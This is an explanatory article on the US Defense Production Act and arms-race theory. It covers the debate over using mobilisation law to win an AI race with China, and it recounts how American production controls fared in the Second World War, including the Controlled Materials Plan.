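# Technological arms races and industrial mobilisation law

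## What an arms race is and what a mobilisation law can do

An industrial mobilisation law gives a government standing power over private production for defence. The government can use it to put its own orders ahead of everyone else's, to ration scarce supplies, and to pay for factories that firms would not build unaided. The best-known example is the United States' Defense Production Act (DPA), which Congress passed in September 1950 to supply the Korean War and has renewed, with occasional gaps, since. Its drafters had steel and tanks in mind, but some lawyers and officials now want to use it to keep the United States ahead of China in artificial intelligence (AI). In *A DPA for the 21st Century*, the national security lawyer Jamie Baker (2021) argued that the act already covers the chips, data and computing power that AI needs, and that its powers might help in a technological "arms race".

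To judge that proposal, we need some idea of what an arms race is and a more exact idea of how the act can affect a factory's output.

### Races and the security dilemma

In an arms race, rivals build up military capability, each mainly in response to the other. The word "mainly" matters, because two countries can rearm side by side for reasons that have little to do with each other. Between the world wars the British physicist Lewis Fry Richardson made the difference exact. Let x be one side's stock of arms and y the other's. In Richardson's model the first side arms at the speed

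dx/dt = ky − ax + g

and a matching equation covers the second. Here k is how strongly the first side reacts to its rival's stock, a is how much the burden of its own arms holds it back, and g is the arming it would do anyway, out of ambition or grievance. If the two sides' reactions, multiplied together, exceed their restraints, multiplied together, the stocks grow without limit. Otherwise they can settle at some level. Where g drives most of the growth, the rival could stop tomorrow and the build-up would carry on, so "arms race" is the wrong name for it.

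"Technological race" is a looser term than "arms race". It describes rivals hurrying to develop a technology, not necessarily a weapon, because each expects an advantage from being first or ahead.

Some of these races have a finish line. In the early 1940s American and British scientists feared that Germany would build a working atomic bomb before they did. One side would then have a bomb and the other would not, so a lead of six months could in principle decide the race. Most technological rivalries, such as those in jet engines, submarines or computer chips, have no finish line. The leader's margin shrinks unless the leader keeps improving, and a one-time gain of six months is worth roughly six months. A rivalry can also change from one kind to the other, as happened after the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949 and the contest shifted to numbers of bombs and to missiles. The distinction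 matters for mobilisation law because some of the powers below work within weeks but do not change the long run, while others take years to have any effect and then continue to work.

An arms race can also start without any state wanting one. In a security dilemma, steps that one state takes for its own safety make another less safe and prompt it to respond. The political scientist John Herz coined the term in 1950. In 1978, Robert Jervis argued that the dilemma is most severe when attacking is easier than defending and when a state cannot tell its neighbour's defensive preparations from offensive ones. Industrial capacity is ambiguous in this second way, because a new chip plant or explosives works looks much the same whatever its owner intends.

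### Title I: whose order comes first

The act originally had seven titles, or parts, of which Titles I, III and VII remain. All three depend on the phrase "national defense", which covers much more than the armed forces. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), it includes military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space, emergency preparedness, and the protection and repair of critical infrastructure. Congress added the last two long after 1950. In *The Defense Production Act*, Colin Grabow (2026), writing for the free-market Cato Institute, complains that administrations of both parties now use this "ever-expanding definition" to subsidise industries they favour.

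Title I lets the president give a contract priority, which includes making a firm accept it. It also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities, which means controlling how they are shared among users. Under the Commerce Department's rules, an allocation can be an order to reserve capacity for government work, an instruction to take or stop a particular action, or a cap on how much of a material may go to a given use.

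The legal bar for ordinary priority contracts is low. The president, or an official with delegated power, need only deem the contracts "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense", and can then require "any persons he finds to be capable of their performance" to accept them. The test for controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market is much stricter. The president must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government has no other way to meet defence needs without disrupting the market badly enough to cause "appreciable hardship".

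The Congressional Research Service says this second test applies to all of Title I, but the statutory wording Baker quotes applies it only to general distribution. Practice fits that narrower reading, because the Defense Department alone uses Title I more than 300,000 times a year without a presidential finding of scarcity each time. A separate clause on domestic energy supplies requires three findings of its own. The government used that clause to direct energy sales during the California energy crisis of 2000–2001.

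The US government routinely prioritises contracts through a Commerce Department regulation, the Defense Priorities and Allocations System. A contract given priority under this system is called a rated order, and its rating is either DO or DX. DO is the ordinary rating. DX is for programmes of the highest urgency, and only the secretary or deputy secretary of defense can approve it. When orders conflict, a supplier must fill DX orders first, then DO orders, then unrated ones. If the conflicting orders have the same rating, the one with the earlier delivery date goes first.

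### One rated order, from the Army to the steel mill

Suppose the Army needs 20 large power transformers for its bases. According to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026), a presidential determination lists transformers among the grid components "essential to the national defense". The contracting officer includes four things in the order: the rating and programme symbol; a definite delivery date, since "as soon as possible" does not count; a signature; and a statement that this is a rated order the supplier must handle under the regulation. The manufacturer then has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order in writing, or 10 for a DX order.

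A firm that receives a rated order from the Army usually has to accept it, even if it is fully booked with unrated orders or has a better offer. It may not charge the Army more than it would charge a comparable customer without a rating. If the firm cannot meet the delivery date, it must reject the order and offer the earliest date it can manage. It must also reject a rated order that would interfere with orders of equal or higher rating that it has already accepted.

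A firm may also choose to refuse an order if the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale or payment, if the firm does not supply the item to anyone, or if it makes the item only for its own use and has not sold any for two years. These exceptions matter little to a transformer factory, but lawyers dispute how far they would protect a technology company from an unfamiliar government demand.

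After accepting the order, the manufacturer needs core steel, copper and insulation. If it must buy these to meet the Army's delivery date, it places its own rated orders, which carry the Army's rating. The steel mill then has the same duties as the manufacturer, even if it has never dealt with the Army, and passes the rating to its own suppliers. Small purchases don't need a rating if they will arrive on time without one. Each firm has to rearrange its schedule only as far as the delivery date requires.

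If a supplier stalls, the manufacturer can ask the government to step in. Wilful disobedience is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. Few firms would comply willingly if customers could sue them over delayed orders, so another section of the act shields them from those damages claims.

### What happens to the queue

Suppose a factory makes 100 transformers a year and has 300 on order when the Army orders 20 more. Without a priority rating, the Army's transformers would start to arrive in three years. With one, the factory builds them next and finishes in about ten weeks. The customers already waiting get theirs about ten weeks later, because the factory still makes only 100 a year.

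The rating moves waiting time from one set of customers to another without reducing the total. Twenty transformers arrive three years sooner, which saves 60 transformer-years of waiting, but 300 others arrive a fifth of a year later, which adds 60.

Moving a government order ahead of civilian ones can still benefit the country greatly, for example if an air base would have no power without a new transformer, while a typical civilian buyer who had to wait would open a housing estate in the autumn instead of the summer. But the gain depends on the government's order being a small and unusually urgent part of the total. If the Army wanted 200 of the next 300 transformers, or if half the customers could get a priority rating, the rating would help each of them much less and delay everyone else much more.

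### Title III: paying for capacity

Title III is the part of the act that can change the 100. It lets the government guarantee a private loan, lend directly, buy goods outright, pay a subsidy, or sign a purchase commitment, a promise to buy future output on agreed terms. The commitment is often the cleverest of these tools because a firm that doubts whether demand will last can borrow from a bank against it, and the government may have to buy very little if ordinary customers turn up.

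The conditions for using Title III are stricter than those for a priority rating. Baker counts seven determinations that the president must make, including that the product is essential to national defence, that industry "cannot or will not" provide the capacity in reasonable time without help, and that Title III is the most cost-effective, expedient and practical way to get it.

Congress also has a formal say. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress must receive notice before loans or guarantees pass a cumulative $50 million, and purchases, commitments and subsidies above that figure need an act of Congress. But the president can waive these requirements in a national emergency, or to avert a shortfall that would severely impair national defence, and presidents do so fairly regularly. Joe Biden waived them in February 2023 for certain supply chains, and Donald Trump did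 so in each of a series of energy determinations in April 2026.

Funding limits Title III, because the government can spend only what Congress has appropriated. Congress has appropriated at least $13.1 billion for the DPA since fiscal year 2020, including $10 billion for the pandemic. The Defense Department requested about $30.4 billion for fiscal 2027 alone. Recipients must be "domestic sources", a term that includes Canadian firms and, in some circumstances, British and Australian ones.

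Suppose a purchase commitment persuades the transformer factory's owners to build a second line, which takes two years and then adds 50 transformers a year. Output does not change during those two years, so the factory makes 200 of the 320 transformers on its books, starting with the Army's 20. It then makes the other 120 in under ten months, where the old plant would have needed more than fourteen. The last civilian customer gets its transformer after 2.8 years, sooner than the three years it expected before the Army placed its order.

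Only the last 60 of the 300 transformers arrive sooner. Those nearer the front of the queue are delayed by up to ten weeks, because the new line has not yet made up the lost output. The larger benefit comes later. If utilities keep ordering 100 transformers a year, the enlarged factory shortens its queue by 50 a year, while the old one would never have shortened it.

Priority reorders the queue, while finance can increase output, but the calculation assumes that the second line gets its steel and skilled winders. If core steel is the bottleneck, meaning the input whose shortage limits the pace of the whole effort, a new assembly line will stand idle until somebody pays for a steel line as well. The commitment also doesn't help anyone who needs a transformer this year.

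### Title VII: finding out, and letting firms talk

To find the bottleneck, the government has to know what is inside private factories. Title VII, which also contains the act's definitions, lets it obtain from any person the information needed to administer or enforce the act. It can send out industry surveys and back them with subpoenas. Baker describes a natural use for this power. When a key item comes wholly from abroad, a survey can show which American companies could make it, and the government can then pay them to do so under Title III. The law keeps most of what firms hand over confidential. Refusal carries a maximum fine of $10,000, which is little for a large company, although a court can add up to a year in prison.

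This power is more intrusive than the modest fine suggests. When President George H. W. Bush signed the act's renewal in 1992, he warned that in peacetime the provision "would intrude inappropriately in the lives of Americans" who own and work in businesses.

Title VII also provides for voluntary agreements that let competing firms plan production together with protection from antitrust law. Ashley Roque (2026), in *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential 'collusion' through Defense Production Act*, quotes the Pentagon's industrial policy chief, Michael Cadenazzi, on the appeal of these agreements. Officials could describe a supply chain problem to companies and let them work on it together, or in his words "essentially collude". Title VII also includes provisions that have little to do with production orders, such as a reserve of business executives whom the government can call up in an emergency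 and the legal basis for the committee that screens foreign investment.

### When the act expires

Most of the DPA expires unless Congress renews it. Congress has done so at least 53 times since 1950, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026), sometimes for five or six years and sometimes for a few months. In the past 40 years, Congress has let the act lapse at least twice, from October 1990 to August 1991 and again in October and November 2025. A few sections never expire, including the shield against damages claims, the provision for voluntary agreements and the screening of foreign investment.

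The latest renewals have been short. After the act lapsed in 2025, Congress extended it to 30 January 2026, and then, through the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, to 30 September. The president signed the next extension, part of a stopgap spending law, H.R. 6500, on 2 September 2026 (White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law*, 2026). The law's one-sentence DPA clause, printed in the Congressional Record (2026) in August, replaces 30 September with 11 December 2026.

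On 8 December, three days before that deadline, Congress had not changed the date and was considering two large bills. One was the annual defence authorisation bill for fiscal 2027. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released negotiated text that day. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the House had released its own version and that differences remained to be settled. A defence bill is a suitable place for a renewal, since Congress used one in 2018 and again in December 2025.

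The other was a further stopgap, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026), which would move the general funding deadline to 19 March 2027. Congress would still have to extend the DPA separately, because the September law gave the act its own expiry date. A House reform bill would set that date at September 2031.

Even if the act lapses, contracts and guarantees that the government has already made under it remain valid, and the armed forces have some priority powers under other statutes. The first Bush administration used those powers during the Gulf War, which fell within the 1990–1991 gap. But the government loses the broad power to start anything new, along with the confidence of firms that are deciding whether to build based on a federal promise.

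### Comparable laws elsewhere

Other governments hold similar powers but can use them under different conditions. China's National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 provides for reserves of strategic materials and surveys of industrial capacity in peacetime. Its strongest powers, such as requisitioning civilian property and switching firms to military production, require a formal decision to mobilise when the country's sovereignty, unity, territory or security is under threat. The European Union's Chips Act of 2023 allows priority orders for semiconductors only after the member states' governments, acting in the Council, have declared a supply crisis. Even then, the European Commission can impose them only on plants with a special status under that law, or on firms that agreed to the possibility of such orders when they took public money. Canada's Defence Production Act of 1951 is mostly a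 purchasing law that puts one minister in charge of buying defence supplies and organising the industries that make them. The American act stands out because a contracting officer can put a DO rating on an Army order without a war or a declared emergency.

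## The argument for using production law to win an AI race

Since 2021, a national security lawyer, a congressional commission, several think tanks and a former AI researcher have proposed that the government use its industrial power to support American AI. Some never mention the Defense Production Act, and the others want to use different parts of it.

### What the proposals ask for

Baker is the most cautious and would save the strongest power, allocation, for an emergency, such as a war or an AI "breakout" that gives another country a decisive security advantage. Until then, the government could make fuller use of the rest of the act. Title III money could pay for an American source of extreme ultraviolet scanners, the machines that print the finest patterns on chips. Only one company, in the Netherlands, makes them. Priority ratings could secure chips and cloud computing for the government.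 Baker also thinks the survey power in Title VII could matter as much as Title I, because officials could use it to follow AI research and forecast breakthroughs. When Baker wrote, the Commerce Department had not published an assessment of the American AI industry since 1994.

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, went much further. The first of the 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was a "Manhattan Project-like program", named after the American effort to build the atomic bomb, to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the commission defined as systems at least as good as people across all cognitive domains. It asked Congress to fund multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and to have the secretary of defense give a DX rating to "items in the artificial intelligence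 ecosystem".

Rating an "ecosystem" would be unusual, because the Pentagon normally gives a DX rating to a particular programme. Nadia Schadlow's *Rebooting the Defense Production Act*, published by the Hudson Institute, recounts how Defense Secretary Robert Gates gave one in 2007 to the mine-resistant vehicles that troops needed in Iraq, which put them first in line for steel. An "ecosystem" has no clear boundary and could include chips, servers, cooling equipment, transformers and gas turbines. An AI order for any of these would go ahead of the Army's ordinary DO orders. Giving so many orders a DX rating would also weaken the priority it gives each one.

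All 12 commissioners voted for the report, but it contains little support for its leading recommendation. In Hyperdimensional's *Questions Unasked and Unanswered*, the policy writer Dean Ball observed that AGI seems to be mentioned nowhere in the report's some 800 pages outside that recommendation, even though the report has a detailed section on AI competition with China. He thought the recommendation read "like an insertion". It could still be right, but readers have to look elsewhere for the argument.

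Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, gives the fullest version of the argument in the essay series *Situational Awareness*. The chapter *IV. The Project* predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the government will be running an AGI project, after the leading companies have more or less voluntarily merged and Congress has appropriated trillions of dollars for chips and power. Whoever leads the project would have to put the economy on a "wartime footing" to make hundreds of millions of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train AI models. The chapter doesn't mention the DPA. Aschenbrenner calls its main claim descriptive, but the chapter is also plainly advocacy, since it presents the project as the only sane option. It argues that a government could protect the models from Chinese spies, provide a proper chain of command, and slow down for safety when competing firms would not.

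The political part of the forecast had not come true as of 21 May 2026, according to Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*. There had been no merger, Congress had not provided trillions of dollars, and the government had not invoked the DPA for such a project. Dubach treats this verdict as provisional because some of the forecast's deadlines run to 2028 or later.

Benson Pham, a recent politics graduate, wants a looser partnership that does not depend on the DPA. *Arsenal of Democratic Cognition*, Pham's paper in the Hamiltonian Journal, proposes a National AGI Consortium modelled partly on the War Production Board of the Second World War and partly on SEMATECH, a chip-research consortium that American firms and the Defense Department funded equally. Private members would hold a majority on the board and match federal money. The consortium would coordinate power permits and grid connections,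 pay for research that no single firm would fund, and build no AGI products of its own. It would close after five years unless Congress renewed it.

The Institute for Progress (2025), a think tank, offered the most usable plan for the DPA itself in a submission to the White House in March 2025. It proposed "Special Compute Zones", regions where companies could quickly build AI clusters of at least five gigawatts, each drawing as much power as several nuclear plants. The government would use Title I to direct gas turbines and transformers to the zones, and Title III to provide loans. In return, companies would have to secure their systems against state-backed hackers. The institute reasoned that a firm that paid for that much security on its own would fall behind its American competitors, so the government has to make it worthwhile for all of them.

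Calls for some kind of partnership have continued since. The Atlantic Council's *US Leadership in the Age of AI* (2026), published after the release of Anthropic's Mythos model, called for a new form of public-private cooperation to keep the American lead.

### Five premises

None of these authors sets out every step from "AI is a race" to "use the DPA". The full argument needs five premises:

1. Being first or ahead in AI brings a large and lasting advantage.
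2. A shortage of physical inputs, or of access to them, limits the leader.
3. The statute reaches those inputs, in law and in fact.
4. Using it adds output or speed and does not merely move resources around.
5. The gain exceeds the cost in safety, in rivals' reactions and in civil liberty.

### Whether a lead lasts, and what limits the leader

Premise 1 depends on whether the lead lasts. A lead lasts if it is self-reinforcing, for example because today's AI systems speed up research on the next ones, or if the leader can use it to stop others catching up. It doesn't last if rivals can copy the leader's methods or steal its models within months.

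Aschenbrenner accepts the strongest form of the premise, that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, would bring "a decisive economic and military advantage" and that a lead of a few months could decide a war. Beall (2025) told a House committee that the United States is in two races with China, one for commercial, military and geopolitical advantage and one towards superintelligence. Premise 1 could easily be true of one race and false of the other, since a company that releases a coding tool six months late can still sell it.

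Others doubt that anyone has made the case. Wichita State University (2025), in its comments on the White House's AI plan, called winner-take-all arguments "tenuous", partly because there is no agreed definition of AGI, so it is unclear what winning would mean. The Obsolete Newsletter called the commission's evidence for a militarised race "threadbare".

Pham warns that Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones from years to months, a point often cited in favour of using production law. The narrowing makes the American lead look precarious, but it also suggests that leads in AI don't last, unless the last stage before AGI turns out to be very different from the earlier ones.

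One test of premise 2 is whether giving the leading companies more of the supposedly scarce resource would bring better models sooner. If so, that resource is the bottleneck. Pham points to waits of up to seven years to connect a data centre to the grid in some places. Patrick McSpadden, a retired Air Force intelligence officer, argued in *Stars and Stripes* in June 2026 that Americans still treat AI as mostly a software race while China builds the power and chip plants that AI depends on. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) points out that most AI chip fabrication and packaging happens in Taiwan, and that moving it to the United States would take years.

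Access to inputs can be scarce even when the inputs themselves are plentiful. A country may have plenty of GPUs, but an intelligence agency may still have to wait for time on them because commercial customers have booked them all. A priority rating suits that kind of shortage well.

The premise fails where the leader is short of something other than goods. Baker quotes a commission on AI, created by Congress, that called the lack of skilled people the "single greatest inhibitor" to the government's own use of AI for national security. Permits can also be the obstacle. Ordering more turbines will not help if one is already sitting in a yard because a power plant has no permit.

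### Whether the act reaches the shortage

Even if the DPA covers AI in general, as Baker argues, particular orders could face legal challenges. There is the dispute over whether a firm must supply something it doesn't normally make, and the regulations also leave unclear whether priority orders bind universities. Presidents have hardly used the allocation power since the Korean War, so nobody knows how far a court would let them go. Baker lists six likely grounds for lawsuits, including free speech, unreasonable search, and the claim that the order is unrelated to national defence. Since Baker wrote, the Supreme Court has strengthened its "major questions" doctrine, under which the executive needs clear words from Congress before it claims a power of vast economic importance. That could make the DPA's broad language, once its great advantage, a weakness in court.

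Congress may also narrow the act. According to the Congressional Research Service, the House reform bill would limit the priority power to a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. The responsible committee approved the bill 41–0 in April 2026. If it became law, a president who wanted a DX rating for AI would have to declare an emergency first.

Even a legal order can fail to achieve its purpose. A rated order from Washington does not bind a chip plant in Taiwan or the scanner maker in the Netherlands. The DPA also does not clearly override environmental and safety rules. Baker notes that when Congress wants a law to do that, it usually says so expressly. This may be why the Foundation for American Innovation's *Developing an AI Action Plan* asks for the national security exemptions in the environmental statutes themselves, along with emergency powers over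 military construction.

The Pentagon's DPA office also has too few staff and too little expertise to judge the projects it funds, according to Schadlow. At one point in fiscal 2025, officials had committed only about 18 per cent of $2 billion.

### Whether using it adds anything

The transformer factory in the previous section shows how premise 4 can fail, since a priority rating moves the Army up the queue without increasing the number of transformers made. Philip Rossetti of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, makes this objection more generally in Reason's *The Defense Production Act Has Become a License for Central Planning*. He argues that the government uses the act to reorganise the market under White House direction, not to raise overall production, and that this harms whoever loses the diverted resources.

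This objection is strong against Title I and weaker against Title III, which can pay for a second production line. But public money adds output only if the firm would not have built the line anyway. Pham cites an estimate that AI data centres worldwide will need $5.2 trillion of investment by 2030. The $13.1 billion or more that Congress has appropriated for the DPA since fiscal 2020 is about a quarter of one per cent of that. So little federal money could matter only for specific investments that private investors avoid, such as making a component with one buyer or building a plant that would fail if the AI boom ended.

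A supporter could reply that AI is urgent enough for the housing estate to wait for its transformer. That is a fair answer where AI companies are stuck behind less important customers, but they may already be near the front of the queue because they can pay more. The supporter would also be accepting that others will be worse off, so the case depends more heavily on premise 5.

Schadlow defends the act but shares some of this worry. She argues that the DPA can fill gaps that would otherwise stop weapons production, mobilise the country in a crisis and, if officials planned better, strengthen the defence industry permanently. She quotes a former defence official, Eric Chewning, who asked, "Are we actually expanding the defense industrial base, or just plugging holes?" She acknowledges that no comprehensive study has measured whether past spending strengthened the industry permanently.

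Schadlow thinks part of the problem is that the government keeps choosing the wrong tool. The fiscal 2025 snapshot contained 28 grants and no loans, guarantees, purchases or purchase commitments. A grant may rescue one company, but a guarantee or a promise to buy can attract private investment for a whole line of production. She therefore wants the government to use Title III differently, while Rossetti would prefer that it use Title III less.

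### What it might cost

Premise 5 covers three kinds of cost, and the people who worry about one often don't mention the others.

*Situational Awareness* argues that a government project would improve safety, because a single project with a comfortable lead could give up some of it to make the system safe. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) warns that a careless or insecure project could harm national security more than leaving development to companies would. Which is right depends on how the government would run the project and whether officials with a lead would agree to give some of it up.

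Rivals' reactions could also cancel the gain. The essay *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that *Situational Awareness* makes the dangerous world it predicts more likely by framing AI as a matter of national survival. This is another case of the security dilemma, because if Beijing answers an American DX rating with a crash programme of its own, the United States may end up with more computing power but no larger lead.

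President Biden's use of the DPA in 2023 to make AI developers report on their most powerful models raised concerns about liberty. The National Taxpayers Union objected in *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* that wartime powers would turn the executive branch into a "gatekeeper for AI", with officials deciding what counted as safe.

Many free-market critics would object to using production law even if AI did not exist. Grabow, for example, complains of subsidies to favoured industries. The R Street Institute's *What's the Defense Production Act and Why Do We Care?* grants that the act may have a place in wartime, when markets do fail, but argues that it lets politicians order the production of scarce goods without asking why they were scarce.

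The R Street Institute's *President Biden's Defense Production Act power grab* also points out that America won both world wars without the DPA, because Congress passed special laws when it saw the need. But the laws of 1941 and 1942 gave the president much the same kind of power, and Harry Truman presented the DPA as their continuation. The history is therefore a stronger argument against keeping the power in peacetime than against using it at all. A supporter would add that drafting a new law takes time, which the country would not have in a race measured in months.

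Some defenders and critics want the same reform for different reasons. Zakheim (2024), the director of the Ronald Reagan Institute, told Congress that the American military was losing its superiority and that the act should focus on national security again. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Trump's Executive Order Marks a Key Step* also calls for a tighter definition of national defence, and for automatic time limits, to restrain the president. A tighter definition might still cover munitions plants but exclude a commercial data centre.

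### Accepting some premises and rejecting others

The argument needs all five premises, so it is much weaker than any one of them. Someone who gives premise 1 an 80 per cent chance of being true, and each later premise an 80 per cent chance if the earlier ones are true, should give all five together about a 33 per cent chance. Even if the argument fails, there may be other reasons to use the DPA for AI.

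Many people who accept that there is an AI race do not propose using production law to win it. The Foundation for American Innovation would speed up data centre construction mainly through changes to permitting. McSpadden wants the Pentagon to help protect the grid and opposes licensing rules that would favour the biggest AI companies, but does not ask for rated orders. The Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* calls for an effort modelled on the 2020 vaccine programme, although that programme relied partly on DPA priority ratings.

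One can also support mobilisation without believing that one side will win an AI race. In its comments, Wichita State is sceptical of winner-take-all AI but calls for a production effort on the scale of the Second World War to improve cybersecurity. Joel Dodge, whose proposals appear in Vanderbilt University's *Civilian Mobilization Under the Defense Production Act*, would use the act to obtain chips for a public computing cloud.

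Safety could be another reason to use production law. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* suggests that the president might be able to use the DPA's power over contracts to bring private AI companies into one project, though it takes no position on whether that would be wise. A government that feared an accident more than China could want that control to slow development down. Its argument would not need premise 1, and it would count a delay in releasing the most powerful model as a success.

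## American war production and the atomic bomb, 1940 to 1953

American output grew enormously during the Second World War, and supporters of mobilisation usually cite the war as proof of premise 4, that using production law adds output or speed. But the government used several tools at once, from priority ratings to public money for factories, and some worked much better than others.

### What the country made

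The munitions and military spending figures in this table come from *The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996). The aircraft and ship figures are rounded official totals. Deadweight tons measure how much weight a ship can carry.

| Year | Munitions ($ billion, 1943 costs) | Military aircraft | Merchant ships (million deadweight tons) | National security spending (% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
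| 1940 | 2.8 | 6,000 | under 1 | 2.2 |
| 1941 | 8.5 | 19,000 | 1 | 9.3 |
| 1942 | 31.6 | 48,000 | 8 | 29.8 |
| 1943 | 56.4 | 86,000 | 19 | 42.1 |
| 1944 | 61.3 | 96,000 | 16 | 44.7 |

Between 1940 and 1944, annual military spending grew by $89 billion at 1943 prices, while the economy grew by $70 billion. Economic growth therefore supplied about four-fifths of the increase, and a fall in non-military output supplied the rest.

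This growth appears to support premise 4, but much of it came from putting idle people and plants to work. Rockoff (2025), in *Reflections on Alexander Field's The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization*, reports that unemployment fell from 10.9 per cent in May 1940 to 1.5 per cent by August 1945. A country that started with less idle capacity would have to divert more resources from civilian uses.

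### Why the first priority system failed

The government began with priority ratings. In June 1940 Congress let the president put Army and Navy orders ahead of private ones, and officials started to rate contracts A, B or C, with ten grades within each letter. A factory had to finish its A-1 work before its A-2 work.

The system broke down because officials lost nothing by giving a contract the top rating, A-1, but might be blamed if they rated it A-2 and it ran late. Prime contractors could also rate the orders they placed with their own suppliers, and they too tended to choose A-1. Soon so many orders were rated A-1 that a steel mill could not use the rating to decide which to fill first. Landon-Lane and Rockoff describe an A-1 rating by then as merely a "hunting license" for materials.

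Officials responded by adding more grades at the top. In November 1941 they split A-1 into ten grades, from A-1-a to A-1-j, and later they added AA and AAA ratings above those. The new grades then became crowded with orders as well.

Priority ratings had another weakness, which more disciplined officials could not have fixed. They determined which orders were filled first, but did not require anyone to add up how much steel all the orders needed. By early 1942 the military wanted more than the economy could produce, as the economist Simon Kuznets warned in a memo that March. Under those conditions, a shipyard could get steel for ten hulls but engines for only six, leaving steel tied up in four ships that could not sail.

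President Roosevelt created the War Production Board in January 1942, a month after Pearl Harbor, to take charge of war production. Its head, Donald Nelson, a former purchasing executive at Sears, let the Army and Navy keep placing orders without the board's approval because he had no staff who could review so many contracts. The board then tried to have each manufacturer report its contracts and stocks so that officials could decide how much it could buy of each material on a long list, but the board had far too few people to do this for all of American industry.

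### How the Controlled Materials Plan worked

Ferdinand Eberstadt, an investment banker who had joined the board, designed the replacement, the Controlled Materials Plan, which the board announced in November 1942. It rationed only steel, copper and aluminium. An agency that had to cut tank production for lack of steel would also need fewer tank engines and welders, so the board hoped that controlling three metals would bring the rest of the programme down to a feasible size.

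Each quarter, the agencies that bought war goods told the board how much of each metal they needed. The board compared the total with the expected supply and gave each agency an allotment. The agency had to fit its programme to this allotment, which it then divided among its main contractors. Each contractor's share came with an allotment number, which worked like a ration ticket. The contractor passed part of its share to its subcontractors, who passed the number on with their own orders until it reached a mill, which supplied metal against it. Firms that sold standard parts to many customers got their allotments directly from the board. Cheating carried the same maximum penalty as under the DPA today.

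In the last quarter of 1943, for example, the agencies asked for 19.6 million tons of carbon steel, and the board expected the mills to make 15.4 million. The board allotted about 85 per cent of the request, which was still more than the expected supply, perhaps because it wanted to keep the mills under pressure.

Unlike a rating, an allotment committed a specific amount of material, so if the Navy got another thousand tons, the board had to find them somewhere. The board also had less to do than under the earlier schemes, because officials no longer needed to know how much copper a particular valve maker used. For this reason Landon-Lane and Rockoff describe the plan as a retreat from central planning, although historians have often praised it as central planning's triumph.

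### Whether the plan made the difference

The writer Eliot Janeway did the most to establish the plan's reputation. He pointed out that munitions output nearly doubled between 1942 and 1943, the year the plan came into force.

Landon-Lane and Rockoff looked at monthly figures instead. The plan became compulsory only in July 1943, when munitions output had reached 86 per cent of its wartime peak. Copper production peaked in June 1943, aluminium in October and steel in March 1944. Production of all three then fell because the military ordered less, although the mills could have made more.

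They also tested whether munitions output grew faster once the plan was in place, allowing for the number of unemployed workers still available. The estimated effect was slightly positive but much too imprecise to distinguish from zero. In the third quarter of 1943, agencies passed on only 93 per cent of the carbon steel that the board had allotted to them. They may have held some back as a reserve, but the unused allotment also suggests that steel was not very scarce.

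Their own explanation is that factories take time to build and that generous contracts did much to coordinate production. Firms and workers rushed into war production much as people had rushed to California for gold in 1849. At 1939 prices, after-tax corporate profits rose from $6.1 billion in 1939 to $9.0 billion in 1942.

The timing evidence is convincing about this particular plan but less informative about government controls in general. In February 1942 the government stopped the production of civilian cars, which freed some of the best mass-production plants in the world just as military orders were rising rapidly. Car makers might eventually have switched to military work for profit, but Americans had money to spend and wanted cars, so without the ban the whole industry probably would not have switched within months.

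### Factories at public expense

Alcoa, the dominant American aluminium producer, had drawn criticism for expanding too slowly before the war. A company in its position could reasonably fear that a plant built for the war would stand idle afterwards. The Defense Plant Corporation, a federal agency that financed factories and leased them to private operators, took on most of that risk. Alcoa then started building, and production tripled between 1941 and 1943. Public loans also brought in competitors, including Richard Reynolds, who used a loan to enter aluminium refining.

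The economic historian Alexander Field estimates that government-owned plant and equipment added about 8 per cent to the private capital of American manufacturing in 1941 and 50 per cent by 1944 (*The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War*, 2025).

So for goods that firms already know how to make, evidence from the war supports premise 4 mainly where the government paid for capacity and promised to buy the product. Title III now provides both tools. Priority ratings, the forerunner of Title I, helped to sort orders until too many orders had the top rating.

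### Did the war make factories more efficient?

A government order might raise output even without a new plant, by pushing managers to find better methods. Economists disagree about whether this happened during the war, partly because they measure different things.

Field (2023), in *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, argues that manufacturing became less efficient. He measured total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labour and capital that go into it:

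productivity growth = output growth − 0.7 × labour growth − 0.3 × capital growth

Field measured output as value added in manufacturing, adjusted for changes in consumer prices. He measured labour by the number of full-time workers and their weekly hours, and capital by combining private and government-owned plant. He compared 1941 with 1948 because wartime prices did not reliably reflect what goods were worth. He treated 1941 as a peacetime year because barely 5 per cent of the defence spending of 1940–1945 had occurred by December 1941.

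On these figures, productivity rose by about 3 per cent a year between 1929 and 1941, then fell by 1.4 per cent a year between 1941 and 1948. Field estimates that it fell by 5.1 per cent a year between 1941 and 1945, though he considers the wartime figures less reliable.

The size of the decline depends partly on how we treat the government's factories, some of which were of little use once the country stopped making bombers. They added 8 per cent to private capital in 1941 and 32 per cent in 1948. If we leave them out of the formula, the decline is much smaller, at about 0.5 per cent a year, but still far from the growth of the 1930s.

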